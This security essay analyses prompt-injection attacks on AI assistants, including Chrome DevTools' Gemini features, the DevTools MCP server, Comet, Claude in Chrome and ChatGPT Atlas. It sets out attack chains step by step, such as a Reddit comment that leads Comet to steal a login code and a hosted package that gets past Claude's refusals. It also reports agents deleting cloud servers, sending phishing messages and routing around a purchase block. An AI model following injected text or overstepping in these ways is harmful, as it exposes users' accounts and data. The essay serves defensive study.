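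Google exempts them on purpose, arguing that developers usually take a quick look at code from "a sketchy corner of the web" before running it and know the risks. That is reasonable for code from a forum, but less so for code that Google's own model writes when the developer clicks for help, and that appears inside DevTools under the heading "Explanation". A quick look may also not be enough, since the developer asked for help because the error was hard to understand.

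DevTools adds a notice to each block of code in an explanation, and the first-use screen includes a warning to developers to use generated code with caution. But the notice is the same for good and bad code, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

How much the attacker gains depends on the page. Code pasted into the shop's live admin page can do nearly anything the administrator can do there, but on a test copy with made-up orders it would give the attacker almost nothing.

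### Links and leaks

The code that displays Gemini's answer almost completely closes off two other routes. An image or link in an answer could carry private data in its address, but Chromium's code for Console Insights replaces an image with its caption and a link with its wording, both in plain text. It also displays raw HTML, the language of web pages, as text.

DevTools does not load images in Gemini's explanations, so if Gemini copies a secret from the prompt into an explanation, only the developer sees it. The input to Console Insights may contain private data and an attacker's text, but the feature lacks the third part of Willison's trifecta, a way to send the data out. This protection is stronger than a warning in the prompt because it works even if Gemini follows all of the attacker's instructions. It would be lost if a later version of DevTools began to load images.

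For phishing, the attacker has to get Gemini to write an address as ordinary text, and the developer has to copy it into a browser tab. The addresses under "Sources and related content" are easier to open, but Gemini's text doesn't determine them. They come from separate data that Google's server sends with the answer, mostly about search results and the sources of quotations.

An attacker might still influence that list through the search. They could publish a page about an invented error, put an unusual phrase from that page into the real error, and hope that Google Search matches the two. The page might then appear as a source, and its text might even reach Gemini in addition to the attacker's text in the error. This is an inference, and it depends on how Google chooses its searches and filters their results.

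A simpler version of the attack uses the "Use search instead" button, which searches Google for the first line of the error without involving a model. Whoever wrote that line therefore chose the search terms. In both cases the developer only arrives at a web page, and the attacker gains nothing unless the developer then types in a password or downloads something.

### Why the attacker's position matters

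A malicious website gains little by attacking its own visitors through Console Insights. Its scripts already run in the page, so getting a visitor to paste code into the Console would give it little extra access. It can also write a false explanation to the Console without Gemini. Visitors might be more likely to believe advice that came from Gemini, but that would matter mainly for actions outside the page, such as installing a package. The attack would also reach only visitors who open DevTools and ask about the site's errors, which most people never do.

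The customer at the shop starts with much less access. They can't run code on the admin page, read other people's orders or log in as an administrator, but a single paste by the developer would let them do all three. The developer has little reason to be suspicious, because the error comes from a website they trust and may have written.

When an advertiser's script runs in a frame from another origin, the browser keeps it out of the surrounding page. But code that a developer types into the Console normally runs in that page. If a message from the frame leads Gemini to recommend the advertiser's code and the developer pastes it into the Console, that code can access the page in ways the browser had blocked.

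In all these cases, prompt injection matters most when it lets attackers do something they couldn't already do. A stranger's text in a trusted site's error is therefore more worrying than anything an untrustworthy site writes about itself.

### The fake alert in an email summary

An explanation or summary can be enough to carry out an attack, as other versions of Gemini show. In July 2025, 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration against Gemini's email summaries. According to IT Brew's *In summary*, the attacker sends an email containing an instruction in zero-size white text on a white background, labelled as if it came from an administrator. When the recipient clicks "summarize this email", Gemini reads the hidden text and adds a false security alert to the summary, with the phone number of a fake support service.

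The attacker needs only the recipient's address to send the email. Johnivan (2025) explains in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* that it needs no attachment for a spam filter to examine. For the attack to work, the recipient must ask for a summary, believe the alert and call the number, where somebody tries to get a password or money out of them. Marco Figueroa of 0DIN pointed out that the victim sees only the alert, not the instruction that produced it. In the delivery-note attack, by contrast, the attacker's text stays visible just above the explanation.

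According to Johnivan, Google responded with several defences: models that look for hidden instructions, reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task, checks on suspicious addresses, a block on outside images and, in some cases, a request for the user's confirmation. Some of these were not yet fully in place. On 15 July, Kev Breen of the security company Immersive found that the trick still worked, although the summary began by mentioning a hidden warning in the email's signature, which might have made a careful reader stop. At that time, neither Google nor 0DIN had seen criminals use the technique on real users.

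Checks on links and images can't do much about a phone number, which is harmless text until somebody calls it. A package name or a line of JavaScript under a console error is also harmless until somebody installs or runs it. But email gives attackers far more chances. An attacker can email a million people directly, most of whom know nothing about hidden text, while an attacker who targets Console Insights has to wait for a developer to run into the right error.

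### The log entry that Gemini explained

Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud users understand their logs, is the assistant most similar to Console Insights. *The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes one attack on Cloud Assist and two on other parts of Gemini. Tenable tested the attacks on mock victims, and Google fixed all three vulnerabilities.

In the attack on Cloud Assist, Tenable sent a web request to a program it had set up as the victim. Tenable put an instruction in the request's User-Agent header, which normally contains the browser's name, and Google's logging service recorded it. The instruction began with characters that closed the quoted part of the log entry early, much as three backticks can do in a Console Insights prompt. When the mock victim asked Gemini about the entry, the summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link. The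 panel shortened the prompt it displayed, so the victim would see the injected text only by expanding "Additional prompt details".

The attacker didn't need an account, but the victim's service had to be reachable by anyone on the internet. The victim could trigger the attack by pressing "Explain this log entry" or by asking a general question that led Gemini to fetch the logs, such as why the app wasn't working for some users. They then had to click the link and enter a password. Tenable noted that an attacker could send the same text to public services across Google Cloud and wait for somebody to investigate.

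This comes close to answering Willison's question, though for a different Google product. An attacker's text entered a trusted system, the mock victim pressed a button to have it explained, and the explanation helped the attacker steal the victim's password. Unlike Console Insights, Cloud Assist made the link clickable. Google's fix was to show links in log summaries as text, much as DevTools does, but this does not prevent Gemini from repeating the attacker's message.

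Besides explaining errors, Cloud Assist had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources. Tenable wrote that it "should be possible" to use injected text to make the assistant search for mistakes in the customer's access settings and put the results into a link. However, Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link.

### When a summary can open a web address

Tenable's attack on personalised search placed an instruction in the victim's search history, which Gemini consulted to tailor its answers. The victim first had to visit the attacker's website, where a script started a series of Google searches containing the instruction. The script stopped each search before the page changed, but the searches still entered the history. Gemini ignored searches that were too long, so Tenable split the instruction across several of them. Adding many searches also made the attack more reliable against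 people with a long search history.

When the victim later used Gemini, it produced a link containing their location and their "saved information" (what Gemini remembers about a user between conversations). The link sent out the data only if the victim clicked it. Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model and strengthened the defences around personalised search.

The attack on Gemini's browsing tool, which opened web pages for Gemini to summarise, worked without that click. An attacker who had got an instruction to Gemini, for instance through the search history, could use it to request a page on the attacker's server with the saved information in the address. Gemini refused a plain version of this request as suspicious, but complied when Tenable imitated the tool's internal command, which Gemini's "Show thinking" display had revealed. Tenable's server then recorded the mock victim's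 data, and the victim saw no strange link. Google says little about the repair except that it now prevents this kind of theft through browsing when the instruction comes from an indirect prompt injection.

Gemini had to open an address to summarize a web page, and that was enough to send data out, even though such a summary looks much like an explanation of an error to the person reading it. Google's existing filters on links and images didn't apply, because the theft happened before any answer appeared on the screen. So whether a feature "only explains" depends on both what the model can do while it prepares the answer and what the answer can contain. Console Insights can draw on Google Search, but its code gives Gemini no tool for opening an address that an attacker chose.

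## Attacks on assistants that can control the inspected page or browser

With Console Insights, an attacker needs the developer to paste the code or install the package. In Google's newer DevTools chat panel, called AI assistance, Gemini can run JavaScript in the page the developer has open, without the developer pasting it. A coding agent connected to Chrome can use every tab in the browser.

### What Gemini can do in AI assistance

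At first Gemini had a single tool in the panel, which ran JavaScript that Gemini had written. Rudenko and Erdogmus chose this because language models can already use Web APIs, the standard functions that browsers offer to JavaScript, and would need a lot of extra training to use new functions. The tool also gives Gemini access to a lot of data. In a notice below the chat box, Google tells developers that it receives "any data the inspected page can access via Web APIs" (Chromium, 2024). On a shop's admin page, this could include customers' names and addresses, even if the developer only asked about a misaligned button.

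In Chromium's 2026 code, Gemini can use the JavaScript tool for questions about accessibility as well as styling. It can also gather material itself by listing the page's network requests and source files and opening one, recording how the page performs as it loads, or checking the page with Lighthouse, Google's auditing tool. An attacker's text therefore no longer has to be near an error to reach Gemini. It can be in a response header or source comment that Gemini reads after choosing to open that request or file. When Gemini picks a file, DevTools labels this "User selected a source file". If that label reaches the model along with the file, it wrongly suggests that the developer chose the text.

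DevTools runs Gemini's code in an "isolated world", a separate JavaScript environment within the same page. The code can read and change what is on the page, but it can't see variables and functions that belong to the page's own scripts, so some secrets stay hidden from it. It can still use Web APIs, including those that send requests. A request from a page to its own site normally carries the developer's login.

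The more important restriction is a check for side effects, meaning lasting changes such as a deleted element. As the code runs, V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, compares it with a list of built-in functions known to have no side effects. The Console uses the same check for autocompletion. According to Google's current documentation, if Gemini's code would modify the page, V8 stops it and the conversation pauses until the developer clicks Continue or Cancel. Gemini can therefore read the page without permission, but changing it should require a click. Sending data to another server should too, since a network request has side effects. Performance recordings and Lighthouse audits start without approval, but the worst they seem likely to do is reload a page at a bad moment.

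A pause before a script runs gives the developer a chance to catch an attack. In Chromium's code, though, Gemini writes both the script and the title and explanation shown with it. If an attacker's text has taken control of Gemini, the attacker also influences the explanation the developer reads before clicking. For example, a script that copies customer records could be titled "Checking related element styles".

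The pause also looks routine, because a legitimate fix changes the page and can trigger it too. Even a genuine style change could in principle leak data, because a style can load a background image from a web address that contains text from the page. A developer who reads the code closely may notice an unfamiliar address, but someone who asked for help with a layout they didn't understand may not.

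Chromium's published instructions for the styling assistant forbid answers about religion, medicine and other unrelated topics, but do not warn that text on the page may come from an attacker. Google may use different wording in practice. According to a comment in the code that selects the instructions, only testers get the published version, while everyone else gets one from Google's server. The omission would matter if the server's version also lacks a warning, since a detailed warning raised the average resistance to injected instructions in HiddenLayer's tests.

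### When the page moves to another site

Chromium's contributor guide *AI in DevTools* requires a new AI assistance conversation whenever the developer selects data from a different origin. Otherwise, an instruction that Gemini read on a hostile page would remain in the conversation when the developer moved on to their webmail, and Gemini might follow it there.

If the page moves to another origin, tools that list or open requests and files return an error with an instruction for the developer to start a new chat. DevTools also clears data that the assistant kept from earlier steps, which Chromium's *AI Agents* describes as a precaution against leaks between origins. Ordinary code enforces this protection, so it doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement.

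However, according to a comment in the code, the check only establishes which document made a request, not where the request went. A page usually loads material from several other sites, and the list of network requests includes those too. An advertising server's response headers can therefore enter a conversation about the shop that displays the ad, without any change of origin.

Chromium's programmers were still adjusting the boundary between origins in 2026. The assistant worked out a source file's origin from the file's address, so a script could fake its origin by declaring a different address in a comment. Chromium later blocked this, and separately tightened the assistant's filtering of source files.

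### A commenter with the powers of a script

Developers use DevTools to run code in pages, so under Chromium's threat model for DevTools, running code there isn't by itself a flaw. Chromium treats prompt injection the same way unless the attack crosses origins or executes unauthorised CDP commands. It calls the side-effect check a "best-effort developer heuristic" for preventing accidents, and doesn't consider bypassing it to change the inspected page a vulnerability.

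This makes sense when the attacker owns the page. An owner gains nothing by tricking Gemini into changing the page, because the owner's scripts can already do everything Gemini's code could do there. They can also do more, since they aren't confined to an isolated world.

The reasoning works less well for somebody who can only leave a comment. Websites display comments as text to prevent cross-site scripting, a serious flaw that would let a commenter act as anyone who viewed the page. Prompt injection offers the commenter another way to get the same result:

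1. The commenter posts a comment that displays badly and contains instructions for a language model.
2. A developer who is logged in as an administrator selects the comment in DevTools and asks AI assistance why it overflows its box.
3. Gemini reads the comment and writes code that uses the site's own functions to change an account or collect private messages.
4. The code runs, either because the developer clicks Continue or because the side-effect check misses something.

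The commenter has now done something that the website and browser would normally prevent. The attack never left the site's origin, so Chromium's exception for cross-origin attacks doesn't apply. An origin identifies the server that supplied a page, and a comment comes from the same server as the rest of the site. Now suppose an advertising server plants the same instructions in a response header, and Gemini's code sends the shop's data to that server. This would appear to count as a vulnerability because data has moved from one origin to another, even though the administrator suffers the same loss and both the comment and the advertisement are text from a stranger.

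The exception for unauthorised CDP commands might cover the commenter's attack, because DevTools uses CDP to run Gemini's code and the developer didn't authorise the commenter's request. But Chromium's policy doesn't define "unauthorised", and Chromium's statement about the side-effect check suggests that the exception doesn't apply.

Chromium's severity scale doesn't resolve the question either. It gives a high rating to exploits that need only standard actions in an open DevTools window, which seems to include asking the assistant a question. But Google still describes AI assistance as experimental, and the scale rates other exploits in experimental features as low if the feature is on by default, and excludes experimental features that are off by default.

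One reasonable defence of the policy is that any language model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction, so if every case counted as a vulnerability, the security team would have one it could never close. Another is that the side-effect check began as a convenience for programmers, and nobody built it to withstand an attacker. However, Chrome's developers do treat ordinary DevTools flaws that break the same-origin policy as security problems. Red Hat's *Bug 2485244 (CVE-2026-10922)* (2026), which doesn't mention AI, describes one in which an attacker had to persuade the user to make certain gestures in the browser.

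The commenter's attack can still do harm despite that defence. It needs only one click from the developer, or perhaps none, whereas the delivery-note attack on Console Insights needed the developer to copy and paste code. But the developer must still ask about the right element on a site where their own login gives them some power, so few developers are likely to be victims.

### From the page to the whole browser

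AI assistance has a "Copy to coding agent" button, which makes Gemini summarise its findings and write a prompt that the developer can paste into a coding agent. If a comment has already misled Gemini, a developer who pastes the prompt passes on the attacker's idea as their own message. The coding agent is then likely to treat it as the user's request, which has much higher priority than text from a web page.

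Google also provides the Chrome DevTools MCP server, a program on the developer's computer that connects a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI directly to a running browser. The server is now part of a set of tools called Chrome DevTools for agents. When the agent calls a tool, such as one that lists console messages, the server converts the call into CDP commands and returns the result. *Give your AI eyes* (Osmani, 2025) lists tools for opening pages, clicking, filling in forms, uploading files, running scripts and reading network requests. The server lets an agent work in several pages, while AI assistance works in only one.

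CDP itself has almost no limits. A member of the Chrome DevTools team who publishes as natorion, in *When your user is an AI agent*, writes that a program connected through CDP can:

- read all cookies, including those that a page's own scripts can't read;
- find every open tab and attach to any of them;
- run JavaScript in any tab and read the data that sites have stored there;
- read the full contents of pages where the user is logged in;
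- watch and intercept network traffic, open addresses and fill in forms.

Many websites use cookies to recognise a logged-in browser, so a thief who copies the right cookie can often use the account without knowing the password.

CDP doesn't require a password either. If Chrome is running with a remote debugging port, a numbered channel for outside programs, any program on the same computer can get the connection details from that port. Google's engineers designed CDP for trusted debugging tools, but a coding agent may follow instructions from a page it is debugging.

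The tools that Osmani lists are narrower than CDP, and none of them simply returns every cookie. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can use an account without copying a cookie by clicking around in a tab where the developer is already logged in. A coding agent that can run commands might also connect to an open debugging port without going through the MCP server.

### Separate profiles and auto-connect

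How much an attacker can gain depends largely on the Chrome profile, the folder that holds a user's cookies, history and settings. By default, the MCP server starts Chrome with a different profile from the one the developer uses for everyday browsing. An optional isolated mode creates a temporary profile and deletes it after each session. Neither protects important accounts that the developer logs in to inside the agent's profile. Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* warns that an agent in a signed-in browser "can effectively act on your behalf".

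Chrome 136 made this separation compulsory for programs that start Chrome with the remote debugging port open. The port no longer works with the default profile, so these programs must choose another data folder, as Chromium's instructions for its own developers confirm. That folder uses a different encryption key. Before this change, a malicious program could start Chrome with the port open and read the user's everyday cookies through it.

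A separate context, which resembles an incognito window, gives much weaker protection. Contexts keep cookies apart so that a tester can use two accounts at once, but they share one browser process. According to natorion, any program connected through CDP can list the pages in every context and attach to any of them.

A separate profile is inconvenient when the fault appears only after a complicated login. In December 2025 Google added an option called auto-connect, which lets an agent into the developer's everyday browser. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) and natorion describe how consent works:

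1. The developer opens a settings page in Chrome and turns on remote debugging, which is off by default.
2. The developer adds the auto-connect option to the MCP server's configuration.
3. Chrome displays a dialog each time the server requests a session, and the developer clicks Allow or Deny.
4. During the session, a banner at the top of the browser states that automated software is controlling Chrome.
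5. The permission ends when the server disconnects or the browser restarts.

After the developer clicks Allow, the agent can reach all the data in the browser profile, according to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*. Google adds that the MCP server sends none of this data to Google, but the agent normally sends what it reads to whichever company runs its model.

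These steps protect well against a program that tries to connect without the developer's knowledge. They do much less against prompt injection, because the developer gives permission before the agent has read anything hostile. Chrome then receives commands to open, click and read, and can't distinguish those that serve the developer's request from those that came from a console message. Some users have asked for a permission that survives a restart. The Chrome team hasn't provided one, on the grounds that other programs on the computer could use it to get at the user's data. Repeating the dialog more often still wouldn't stop an injected instruction.

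### Is one browser one risk?

When Google's tools for agents reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, security dominated the 234 comments. One critic warned that users were "literally one prompt injection away" from giving somebody "unlimited access to all of your everything". The commenter natorion, speaking personally and not for Google, replied that an agent in the browser can indeed see what the user sees, but argued that the criticism treats three situations with different risks as if they were the same.

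For a developer's own machine, natorion compares connecting an agent with giving a tool access to the terminal. Installing a software package can already run a stranger's code, and people accept that. In shared environments, such as test servers and cloud browsers, several people or programs may use the same browser, so natorion recommends separate Chrome processes with separate profiles. The least solved case is a fleet of agents that visit many websites unsupervised. For these, natorion suggests disposable profiles, limits on which sites the agents may visit, and monitoring, but acknowledges that none of these is a complete solution.

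The distinction is useful, but natorion makes the local case sound safer than it is. The comparison with terminal access is fair for deciding whether to trust the coding agent. But the risk of prompt injection depends on whether you can trust everyone whose text the agent might read, and a browser adds many people to that group. The comparison also omits that Chrome normally encrypts the cookies it stores on disk, while CDP returns them in readable form. Natorion's other comparison, with sharing a screen with a helpful colleague, has a similar weakness because a colleague doesn't usually follow instructions that appear on the screen.

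natorion writes that prompt injection "stops being a local inconvenience" when it affects fleets of agents. It could also be considerably worse than an inconvenience for a single developer who is logged in to a company's live systems. A fleet gives an attacker more chances, but each of its agents may have an empty profile with nothing worth stealing, while a developer's everyday browser holds much more to take. The critic's phrase "unlimited access" exaggerates the danger for an agent in an empty profile but is fairly close for one that uses auto-connect. Even then, the attacker still has to get the model to obey, and some websites ask for the password again before important changes.

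### The same message in two browsers

In the online shop from the delivery-note attack, a Console error contains text that a customer wrote. This time, the developer has used auto-connect and asks a coding agent to find out why the orders page fails.

The agent lists the console messages and receives the error with the customer's text inside it. In that text, the attacker falsely blames the error on a setting in the developer's account on another service, and tells the agent to look up the details there and enter them in a diagnostic form. If the agent follows these instructions, it opens the other service in a tab. The developer is already logged in there, so the agent reads the details and submits them to the attacker.

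No browser rule prevents any of these steps. The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop an agent from opening both sites and copying text between them. A developer who is watching might see the unfamiliar form and stop the session, and some coding agents ask before they use a tool. If the developer is away or has told the agent not to ask, the attack can proceed without any human action.

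The agent may never see the message in a clean profile, because the orders page requires an administrator's login. Suppose the developer gets around this by logging in to a test account with a copy of the same order.

| What the attacker wants | Everyday browser with auto-connect | Clean profile with a test account |
|---|---|---|
| Get text to the model | The agent reads the console message | The agent reads the same message |
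| Customer records | The live orders | Copied or made-up orders |
| Mail and other accounts | Any site where the developer is logged in | None |
| A way to send data out | Open an address or submit a form | The same |
| Files and commands on the computer | Whatever the coding agent allows | The same |

A clean browser profile, with no saved logins, reduces what an attacker can gain but doesn't make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. It therefore wouldn't change the result of a test that only counted compliance. The browser still runs on the developer's computer and may be able to reach internal company pages that don't require a login. The coding agent also keeps its own access to files and commands, which may be more useful to an attacker than anything in the browser.

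Google and natorion describe these risks but don't report a demonstrated attack through the MCP server. Google's "harmless example" for AI assistance doesn't involve damaging code. The nearest experiments are in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), from the University of Washington, which covers seven browsers with built-in agents, such as ChatGPT Atlas. In the least restrictive, a successful prompt injection lets a malicious website use the agent to bypass the same-origin policy and steal content from other sites. A coding agent with auto-connect has the same access to tabs and logins and can also run scripts, so an attack like the one on the shop is probably feasible. How often it would work depends on the model and on which actions the coding agent takes without asking the user.

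## Attacks on browser assistants that act across websites

A developer has to turn on auto-connect, but access to the user's logged-in browser is the main selling point of browser assistants such as Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. When the user asks for a flight to London or a reply to an email, the assistant opens the pages, reads them, clicks and types.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, so a person can copy a booking number from an email and paste it into an airline's form. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can leak data in the same way. It reads private data on one page, keeps it in its session history, and later writes it into a page on another site. If the assistant does this because of instructions on the second page, those instructions have caused a data transfer that the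 browser would have blocked had a script attempted it.

A website has little chance of noticing that an attacker is directing the assistant. When the assistant opens Gmail, the browser sends the user's cookies, so the visit looks like it comes from the account's owner. Websites have long had protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. Commonly, the site puts a secret value in each form, which a forged request lacks. This doesn't stop an assistant, because it loads and submits the site's own form, which contains the correct value.

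Data can cross between sites even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a page with private data in a frame inside another site's page, then asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. The agent copied the framed data into the outer page every time, with all three models they tried. Nothing leaked when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection.

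### A Reddit comment and a login code

In July 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet gave its language model part of the open page without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrate an attack that starts with a comment on the discussion site Reddit:

1. The attacker posts a comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it.
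2. The user opens the thread and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. The assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address.
4. It starts a new login with that address, and Perplexity emails a one-time code.
5. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
6. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, and the attacker uses them to take over the Perplexity account.

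The user's only action is the click in the second step. The user must already be logged in to Gmail and, since Reddit requires an account to reply, to Reddit. The attacker presumably also has to act quickly, because login codes usually expire within minutes. But the attacker needs no server, and the stolen data leaves through a public reply on a well-known site, so a filter that blocked unfamiliar web addresses would not have stopped it.

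Chaikin and Sahib question why an assistant summarising a Reddit discussion should be able to open the user's mail at all. The task required only one part of Willison's trifecta, exposure to the attacker's text, but by default Comet also had access to private data and a means of sending it out.

Brave gives dates for the fixes but no version numbers. It reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings on 20 August, then tested again and found that Comet still wasn't fully protected against this kind of attack. In October it described another way to attack Comet. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, the researchers wrote instructions in faint blue on yellow, which a person could hardly see but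 Comet's text recognition could read from a screenshot.

Comet was still vulnerable a year later. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes demonstrations by Zenity Labs at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In one, a calendar invitation made Comet open files on the user's computer and take over an unlocked password manager. Perplexity blocked the file access, but Zenity got around the fix twice.

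### From an email to the inbox, the files and other accounts

Zenity's most detailed attack targets Claude in Chrome, an extension that adds Anthropic's assistant to the Chrome browser. It starts with the email described earlier, which imitates a conversation's structure. The victim must have the extension, be logged in to Gmail in the same browser, and ask Claude to summarise recent messages while the attacker's email is among them. They don't need to open the email.

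Zenity Labs first got Claude to run one line of JavaScript that displayed a pop-up box, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker can run code in a page. Claude refused to run scripts that openly read the page or sent requests, and also refused disguised code. Zenity then put the harmful code in a package on its own server and used the email to make a routine-looking request to load the package and generate a random identifier. The package generated the identifier but also ran Zenity's code inside the victim's logged-in page.

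Claude's caution wasn't enough because the model evaluated only the few words of code it could see, and the dangerous part arrived only when the browser loaded the package.

Once the script was running, it could fetch the victim's messages from Gmail and send them to Zenity's server. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the script runs in Gmail's own page. Claude then finished the summary the victim had asked for, so the victim saw nothing odd.

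| Result | What else had to be true | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's server receives the inbox | Nothing more | Asked for a summary |
| Zenity's account can edit every file in Google Drive | The user is logged in to Drive | Asked for a summary and, if Claude was set to ask first, approved a plan that included Drive |
| Zenity can log in to the victim's Slack, X or Claude account | The service sends login or reset codes or links to that Gmail address | Asked for a summary |

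Zenity's server started a Slack login in the victim's name, and Slack emailed the victim a code. The script in the victim's browser watched the inbox for the code and passed it on. The Drive attack lasts longest because the attacker keeps access to the files even if the victim changes their password.

Claude in Chrome had two permission modes at the time. Claude either acted without asking or, in "ask before acting" mode, proposed a plan with a list of websites for the user to approve. The inbox attack worked in both modes because the tool that ran JavaScript didn't require a site to be on the approved list. The Drive attack needed Drive to be on the list, so the email made Claude add it to the plan. A user would have no obvious reason to refuse a plan to read emails and help with Drive, although a careful one might wonder why a summary requires Drive.

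Zenity doesn't say which versions of the extension it tested, though the dates narrow it down somewhat. Anthropic released the extension to Pro, Team and Enterprise customers on 18 December 2025, according to its *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), and Zenity sent its first report nine days later. On 27 January 2026 the report was marked "Informative", a label for reports that don't call for a fix, and Anthropic told Zenity that a second, fuller report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the problems as still unpatched when Zenity published them.

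Anthropic has since changed how approvals work. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now calls the cautious mode "Manually approve". In this mode, Claude asks before each action in the newer side panel instead of proposing a plan. But the default there is "Automatically approve", in which a separate check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. The guide also lists things Claude may never do, such as making purchases, creating accounts and "completing instructions from emails or web content". A successful prompt injection makes a model do the last of these, so the rule's strength depends on how it is enforced.

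### Other assistants, other kinds of damage

Zenity also attacked ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. SecurityWeek reports that in one attack on Atlas, a comment under a post on X led the assistant to a page with further instructions, and Atlas then opened WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all the victim's contacts. In another version, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

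The attacks also did damage beyond theft. According to Notebookcheck, Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, despite Google's layers of defence, and Copilot corrupted a database. Both assistants did this through programs running on the user's own computer, such as developer tools and database consoles, which often accept any request from the same machine. This is a particular risk for developers, who are likely to have these programs running while they browse.

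Some of the companies released patches, while others said the assistants were working as intended. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in January 2026 and closed Atlas on 9 August. The "as intended" position has some merit, because customers want an assistant that reads a page and acts on other sites, and no single line of code is wrong. But a user who asks for a newsletter subscription and ends up sending phishing messages to friends has still been harmed.

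### How harmless-looking abilities combine

The security company Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents, which it doesn't name because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the assistant's surroundings into four trust zones: the conversation on the user's machine, the company servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Each tool moves data between zones, and a movement that nobody controls properly is a violation. There are four classes:

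- INJECTION brings outside text into the conversation, for instance when the assistant reads a web page or a PDF.
- CTX_IN brings private data from a website into the conversation.
- REV_CTX_IN goes the other way and uses the conversation to change something on a website or in the browser, such as which account is logged in.
- CTX_OUT sends data from the conversation to the outside, where an attacker can see it.

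An assistant needs most of these movements to be useful, and each is easy to justify on its own. The harm depends on which ones an attacker can combine.

| Combination | Trail of Bits' demonstration |
|---|---|
| INJECTION | A document makes the assistant state a false fact or recommend an invented company |
| INJECTION + REV_CTX_IN | A page makes the assistant open a login link, so the user is now working in the attacker's account |
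| INJECTION + CTX_OUT | The assistant puts the user's name, taken from the chat, into a web address and opens it |
| INJECTION + CTX_IN + CTX_OUT | The assistant reads a page on a site where the user is logged in and sends out what it finds |

The combination of INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN is the least obvious, because nothing leaves the browser at first. The user may then type private information into an account they believe is their own, where the attacker can read it.

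Blocking one way of sending data out does little good if others remain. Where the assistant could open only approved sites, Trail of Bits had it request an invented subdomain of an approved one. The page didn't exist, but the browser still had to look up the subdomain's name, which contained the stolen data. This works only for an attacker who can watch unencrypted lookups. An assistant can also obtain private information indirectly. In one test, it searched for nearby restaurants and worked out the user's city from the results, without access to a location setting.

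The Comet attack used all four classes. The Reddit comment was the INJECTION. The assistant then brought the user's email address into the conversation (CTX_IN), typed it into Perplexity's login page (REV_CTX_IN), read the login code from Gmail (CTX_IN again), and posted a public reply (CTX_OUT). If the assistant had been unable to open Gmail, the attacker would have gotten the email address but not the login code.

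Zenity's attack on Claude fits the scheme less well. The email entered the conversation, but the script sent the stolen messages directly from Gmail to Zenity's server and returned only a random identifier to Claude. The attack would therefore have looked like a normal email summary to a safeguard that inspects what the model reads and writes. Assistants that can run scripts also need limits on those scripts.

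Separating websites doesn't stop every attack either, because the attacker's text and the private data can be on the same site. Trail of Bits showed this by sending a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant collected contact names and pieces of other messages. Instagram's chat could also carry the data back to the attacker, much as Reddit did in the Comet attack.

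### The fuzzing study

These demonstrations show what a skilled attacker can do, but not how often such attacks work. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) provides an often-quoted set of figures. Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, which in this case are web pages written by a language model.

Cohen's tool has 248 page templates in 12 categories, such as a fake warning about a suspended account. Each page contains a link or button that the assistant has no reason to click, and text telling it to click, often in comments or invisible elements. The attacker controls the whole page and can see how the assistant responds, but has no access to the model's internals. In each round:

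1. The tool picks a template at random (30% of the time) or has a language model rework one that did well, using the results of the last five attempts.
2. It opens the page in a new tab and starts the assistant, for example by asking for a summary.
3. It waits up to 30 seconds and records whether the assistant clicks the forbidden element.

An attack counts as successful only if it produces the click. This spares anyone from judging whether an answer looks suspicious, but it misses attacks that only falsify the summary.

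None of Cohen's attack success rates were measured on real products. Cohen's main result is that six AI browsers and extensions blocked every simple attack but failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round. The table with that range presents "illustrative" and "projected" values, and the tests used a simplified assistant that Cohen built. Cohen also gives success rates of 73% for attacks on page summaries and 71% for attacks on question answering, but these appear in the abstract and introduction without the number of attempts or any supporting results. The counts of successful attacks for three attacking models (5, 8 and 15 out of 100) are also example data.

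The projection is also inconsistent with its own formula. Cohen gives the chance of evasion at round *i* as 1 − e^(−0.23*i*), which is about 50% at the third round, but the table lists 0–8%.

Cohen's idea that an attacker improves by learning from failures is still sound, and the tool may be useful to companies that want to test their assistants. But the percentages shouldn't be used to estimate anybody's risk.

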